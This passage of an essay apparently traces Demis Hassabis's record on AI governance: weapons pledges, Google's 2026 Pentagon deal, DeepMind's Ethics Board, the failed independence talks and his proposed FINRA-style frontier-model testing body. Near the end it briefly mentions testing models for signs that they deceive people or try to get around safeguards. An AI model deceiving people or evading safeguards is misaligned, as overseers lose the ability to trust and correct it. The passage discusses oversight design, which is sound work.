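On 28 July 2015 he was among the prominent signatories of an open letter on autonomous weapons (copy published by Stop Killer Robots, 2015). The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible within years. They argued that the weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would soon reach terrorists and dictators. If any major power pressed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable". The signatories also admitted to a professional interest, since AI weapons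 might cause a public backlash against the whole field. They asked governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", but the letter, like the one in January, required nothing of its signatories.

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), published on 18 July, agreed that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". They called for international laws against lethal autonomous weapons and, because no such laws existed, promised that they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. Some had signed earlier letters, but this was the first time they had made a promise about their own work, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).

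Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all signed the weapons pledge, according to Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018). *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports that Google DeepMind also signed, as one of more than 160 organisations, but does not name Google itself among the signatories.

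The pledge was narrow. Conn explains that it did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons. Defense One noted that DeepMind could still work for the military, and could even adapt a network like AlphaGo to classify images. The example was topical because Google had just faced a staff revolt over Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The pledge would apparently have allowed Maven, as long as people still decided whom to strike.

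Hassabis told Ford the same thing that year, saying that AI should remain under "meaningful human control" and that this meant banning fully autonomous weapons. Legassick and Harding had used the phrase in their launch post, so the company had already adopted it. The phrase was also vague. Russell and colleagues had listed how to define it for weapons as an open research question, and a person who approves a machine's targets every few seconds is arguably in control.

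None of this required DeepMind to give up much in 2018, since it had no weapons business. After Maven, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and Hassabis helped explain why. In a post on Google's blog, he and Manyika, who had by then joined Google, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. In 2018 Hassabis had told Ford that AI was not a race with China "in that sense".

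In April 2026, Google confirmed that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal. Fortune (2026) noted that Google's management held firm, though it had backed down after a revolt in 2018.

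Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and the combined group builds Gemini. If the 2014 condition still applied as reported, it should have ruled out this agreement. Google may have negotiated the condition away, or may read it as covering only what DeepMind made before the merger.

It is harder to judge whether the 2018 pledge has been broken. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini in a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own, and the contract contains wording on oversight and control. Google also withdrew from a $100 million contest to build drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, so some limits still applied. But DeepMind promised not to "support" the use of such weapons, and a supplier can't reliably keep that promise if it can't veto a use and may not be able to see what happens on a classified network.

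Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, fought the deal from inside the company and then left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That could be true if Hassabis meant since February 2025, but the principles have changed since the 2018 version. Turner also rejects the argument about democracies. He thinks Google could work with Western governments without giving in to every demand from President Trump.

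Like Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had close ties to the military, according to records Biddle (2026) obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned that October over the company's military contracts.

Hassabis and the other signatories of the 2018 pledge said they were holding themselves to a high standard because governments had not yet agreed on laws. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty, so that reason for the pledge still applied when Google signed with the Pentagon.

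## What he negotiated with Google: the Ethics Board and control of AGI

The ban on military use was one of two conditions that DeepMind's founders set when they sold the company. The other was that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee AGI, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023).

### The terms of the sale

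Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept the conditions, so they sold to Google. If that is right, Hassabis gave up money to secure the conditions, which his open letters and pledges never required him to do. But Google had other attractions. Hodson writes that DeepMind was to run as a separate entity, and Hassabis had always insisted that it stay in London.

Accounts differ on whether he needed to sell. He had told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, because he thought this was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he changed his mind after a 2012 auction in which Google paid $44 million to hire the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. DeepMind had joined the bidding but soon dropped out. Hodson says that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games.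 Both accounts could be true, since DeepMind may have had enough money to keep going but not enough to outbid Google for researchers.

The public learned of the board in January 2014 through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, so it was not mainly Hassabis's idea.

Hodson's 2019 article first made the board's powers public. He reported that senior London barristers had drafted a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which both companies signed in the year before the sale. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created". Hodson's source said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. A second source told him all three founders sat on the board.

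That last detail fits badly with the New York Times's description of the board as "independent". A panel that includes all three founders could be independent of Google, but hardly of DeepMind. The contract as Hodson describes it also had a practical weakness, because the board's control began only with AGI and somebody would have to decide that AGI had arrived. The founders would have had a reason to declare it early and Google a reason to declare it late, and it is not publicly known who would have made that decision.

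DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement. Two separate investigations describe a condition about AGI, so it very probably existed, but its strength is much less certain. Hodson's only source for the legal backing spoke while DeepMind's independence was still in dispute, and may have wanted the company's position to look strong.

### The ethics board and the SpaceX safety meeting

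In January 2016, at the press conference where DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, the Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would make any information about the board public. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied, according to *Deep Mind*, a blog's copy of a 2017 Guardian article. He said that the board was internal, that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members, and that it had done nothing major enough to announce. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times in three years, and this was the only answer it got on the record. In February 2016, Hassabis defended the board's secrecy.

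The private record seems much less positive. On 14 August 2015, five months before that press conference, Hassabis and Suleyman brought together an AGI safety board in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX.

Musk had invested in DeepMind after a conversation with Hassabis in about 2012. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there. He was far blunter then than in 2016, when he reassured the Observer, and his reply suggests that he helped to cause the fears he later called extreme.

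Google sent its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied existential risk, also attended. The fullest account is in ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a longer copy of the New York Times article. DeepMind's founders told the meeting that they were pushing ahead but knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned of disinformation and of a public that would blame Google for lost jobs, and argued that Google would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

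According to Mallaby's biography, the meeting ended without agreement. But the argument described in the New York Times was about jobs and money, so it is weak evidence of how these people would have handled a dispute over AGI.

It is unclear whether this group was the Ethics Board in the contract. Metz and colleagues call the SpaceX safety meeting the first meeting of the board that the founders had demanded in the sale. According to the longer copy, the board never met again. Hassabis's remark about educating the members fits their account, because at SpaceX the founders were briefing people who mostly did not work on AI.

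Other details suggest the opposite. "Internal" is an odd word for a board that included Musk, Hoffman and Ord. In 2019, Hodson's sources described the Ethics Board as still existing and including the founders. Silicon Republic also reported a meeting in early 2016, although its reporter may have taken Hassabis's word "convened" to mean that the board had just met.

If there was only one board, Hassabis's phrase "progressing very well" was seriously misleading. The board had met once and agreed on nothing, and by January 2016 Musk had launched OpenAI as a competitor, with Hoffman among the backers. If there were two boards, Hassabis may have been telling the truth about the contractual one, but no public evidence shows that it ever made a decision.

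### The attempt to break away

The Review Agreement, whatever it contained, did not satisfy the founders for long. In 2015, a year after the sale, they began talks with Google about a new structure. Those talks are a little surprising if the founders already had firm legal control of AGI. Perhaps the agreement was weaker than Hodson's source believed. The founders may also have wanted a say over the powerful systems they would build before AGI, which the agreement did not clearly cover.

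Mallaby's biography is the main source for what happened next. The founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If such a board decided by simple majority, and the DeepMind and Alphabet members each voted together, either side would have needed at least two of the independents to win. Alphabet could therefore have lost a vote about DeepMind by as much as six to three, even though it owned the whole company.

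Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected. He had designated AI as key to Google's future, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), and he would have had to share control of it with people he could not overrule.

The founders then planned to leave and gathered pledges of $5 billion, including $1 billion from Hoffman. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, so the pledges would have covered about seven and a half years of losses at that rate. But the money might not have lasted that long, because losses had grown by about 70 per cent in two years and an independent DeepMind would also have had to buy the computing power that Google supplied.

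A more basic problem with the plan was that Google owned DeepMind, so the founders could not take the company with them unless Google agreed. But they could threaten to take the staff. Hodson writes that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and that this loyalty gave him considerable power over Google, because it would rather have those researchers at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. Google seems to have understood the threat. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, it raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

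The founders wanted the new organisation to be a "global interest company", a name that suggests duties to the world as well as to shareholders. This was probably a version of the idea that Parmy Olson later described in the Wall Street Journal, in which DeepMind would have the same legal structure as a nonprofit because no single corporation should control such powerful AI. In 2018 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, an outline of the main points of a deal. The deal then collapsed, and the plan had been abandoned by 2019.

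Olson gave a later date, reporting in May 2021 that DeepMind had told its staff in late April that the talks were over, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Most likely, the ambitious plan failed by 2019 and the two companies kept discussing smaller changes for another two years. DeepMind's statement to The Verge fits this, since it said that over the years it had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group", which would not describe a plan to leave.

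It is also possible that the talks were effectively over in 2019 and DeepMind's leaders delayed telling people. They had reason to wait, since researchers who had joined for the mission might have left. The founders also had a financial reason to avoid conflict. They were originally due to be able to leave with their money from the sale in about 2019, but a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed this back by two years. The new date would have been close to the official end of the talks, though that may be a coincidence.

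Olson also reported that a different ethics board, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Senior Google executives made up most of the council, whereas the founders had asked for a board on which Alphabet would have a third of the seats. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, sat on the council, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was to join.

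### What the founders were after

What the founders were willing to give up makes the talks look most like a sincere attempt to bind a powerful owner. They had turned down Facebook's money, and they proposed a nine-member board on which Alphabet and the independent members could outvote them. People who only wanted to be left alone would not have proposed that. They also had some reason to worry about Page, who was the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Hodson describes Page as sympathetic to DeepMind, but Page may still have had little interest in restraining AI research.

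A more cynical interpretation is that the founders wanted freedom and money, and that safety was their best argument for both. Almost everything they asked for would have given them more say. DeepMind was a wholly owned subsidiary, so even three seats out of nine would have been a gain. The founders also accepted better pay when Google offered it instead of independence.

These motives are hard to separate because the founders believed that their own control was a safety measure. Metz and colleagues write that the founders thought their understanding of the risks made them "uniquely positioned to protect the world". Someone who believes this will sincerely ask for more power on grounds of safety. The belief could still be wrong, and Musk came to much the same conclusion about himself, as did the founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI because they feared it would put commerce ahead of safety.

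The nine-member board would arguably have failed even if everyone had meant well. The independent members would have decided any dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet, and they would have had interests of their own. Musk came to the SpaceX safety meeting in August 2015 and had a rival laboratory by December. Hoffman was ready to put $1 billion into an independent DeepMind after helping to fund OpenAI. Anyone who knows enough about AI to judge DeepMind's work and is important enough for Google to listen to probably already has a stake in the field.

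OpenAI later provided an example of such a board using its power. In November 2023 its directors tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. They had the legal authority to do so, but gave in after five days under pressure from large investors and from employees who threatened to leave with him. A board at DeepMind might have met the same resistance from staff if it had tried to overrule Hassabis. If it had tried to overrule Alphabet, it would have been fighting the company that paid for DeepMind's computers.

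Google's refusal was reasonable in several respects. It had bought all of DeepMind and paid for years of its growing losses, and it told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense after so much spending. Alphabet's shareholders could fairly have asked what they would get in return for giving up control of a technology the business expected to depend on. There is also a safety argument for Google's position, because governments and courts can hold Google responsible for harm that DeepMind's systems do, while it is not obvious whom a board of nine would have answered to. Hodson also found that by 2019 Google had not interfered much with DeepMind, apart from taking over its health division.

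These reasons are much stronger if Google was refusing a new request than if it was backing out of an old promise. If the Review Agreement was as strong as Hodson's source said, Google had already accepted in 2014 that a board would control AGI, and knew then what the research might cost. The contract would settle this, but neither company has published it. Mallaby's account is good evidence of what Hassabis wanted and how he remembers the talks, but it doesn't settle the question because it comes largely from the side that lost. Hodson relied less on Hassabis, but most of his sources were anonymous.

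### Influence inside the company, and rules outside it

"Safety isn't about governance structures," Hassabis said later. He had concluded from all this that influence inside the company mattered more. Events at OpenAI support his first point, but the conclusion is also convenient for someone who spent years trying to get a governance structure, failed and stayed on. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a published contract, but they can't check private influence, which also ends when the person who has it leaves or loses favour.

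Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is one possible test of Hassabis's influence. Turner writes that he sent Hassabis a proposal, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, and that nobody attended to it until Google had signed. This is one unhappy employee's account, and Hassabis may also have supported the agreement, in which case the episode is no evidence of how much influence he had.

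Hassabis's move away from daily operations in August 2026 raised the question more directly. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis wrote that the change would let him "help influence what is to come", but Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that employees were asking whether he would keep any real influence over DeepMind's direction. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that several engineers feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down without him. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

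The US-led standards body that he had proposed three weeks before that move was a governance structure much bigger than the one he failed to get from Google. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, named as its model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerages pay for and the federal government oversees. The new body would work roughly as follows:

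1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from. Weaker models are exempt.
2. The body tests the models that developers volunteer for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
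3. At first the body writes its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it builds its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He had spent months quietly briefing the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials, and he hoped the board would be running by the end of the year.

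This is hard to reconcile with his verdict on governance if he meant it literally. He may have meant only that a company cannot bind itself, which is compatible with wanting a government to do it. An outside standards body would also address the problem that worried him at Asilomar, because it could slow DeepMind and its competitors at the same time, whereas DeepMind's own Ethics Board could have slowed only DeepMind. Nobody would have to declare that AGI had arrived, because control would begin at a measured level of ability.

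The proposal has the same problem as independent directors. The industry would provide most of the money and help write the first tests, and many of the experts qualified to sit on the board would have worked for the laboratories or hope to. FINRA has the advantage that its members sell familiar products. In his essay, Hassabis is still confident about the technical risks, but he writes that nobody knows for sure what will happen with AI and that even the experts disagree. That uncertainty would make it easier for a developer to contest a bad test result.

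Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported a week later that support for the idea was building. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive Hassabis offered was access to the American market. China had already called for a global organisation open to every country. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a LessWrong commentary on the proposal, called what became of the conditions of the sale to Google "a cautionary tale". The comparison is fairest for the voluntary stage, when a laboratory could release its model even if it disliked the body's findings.
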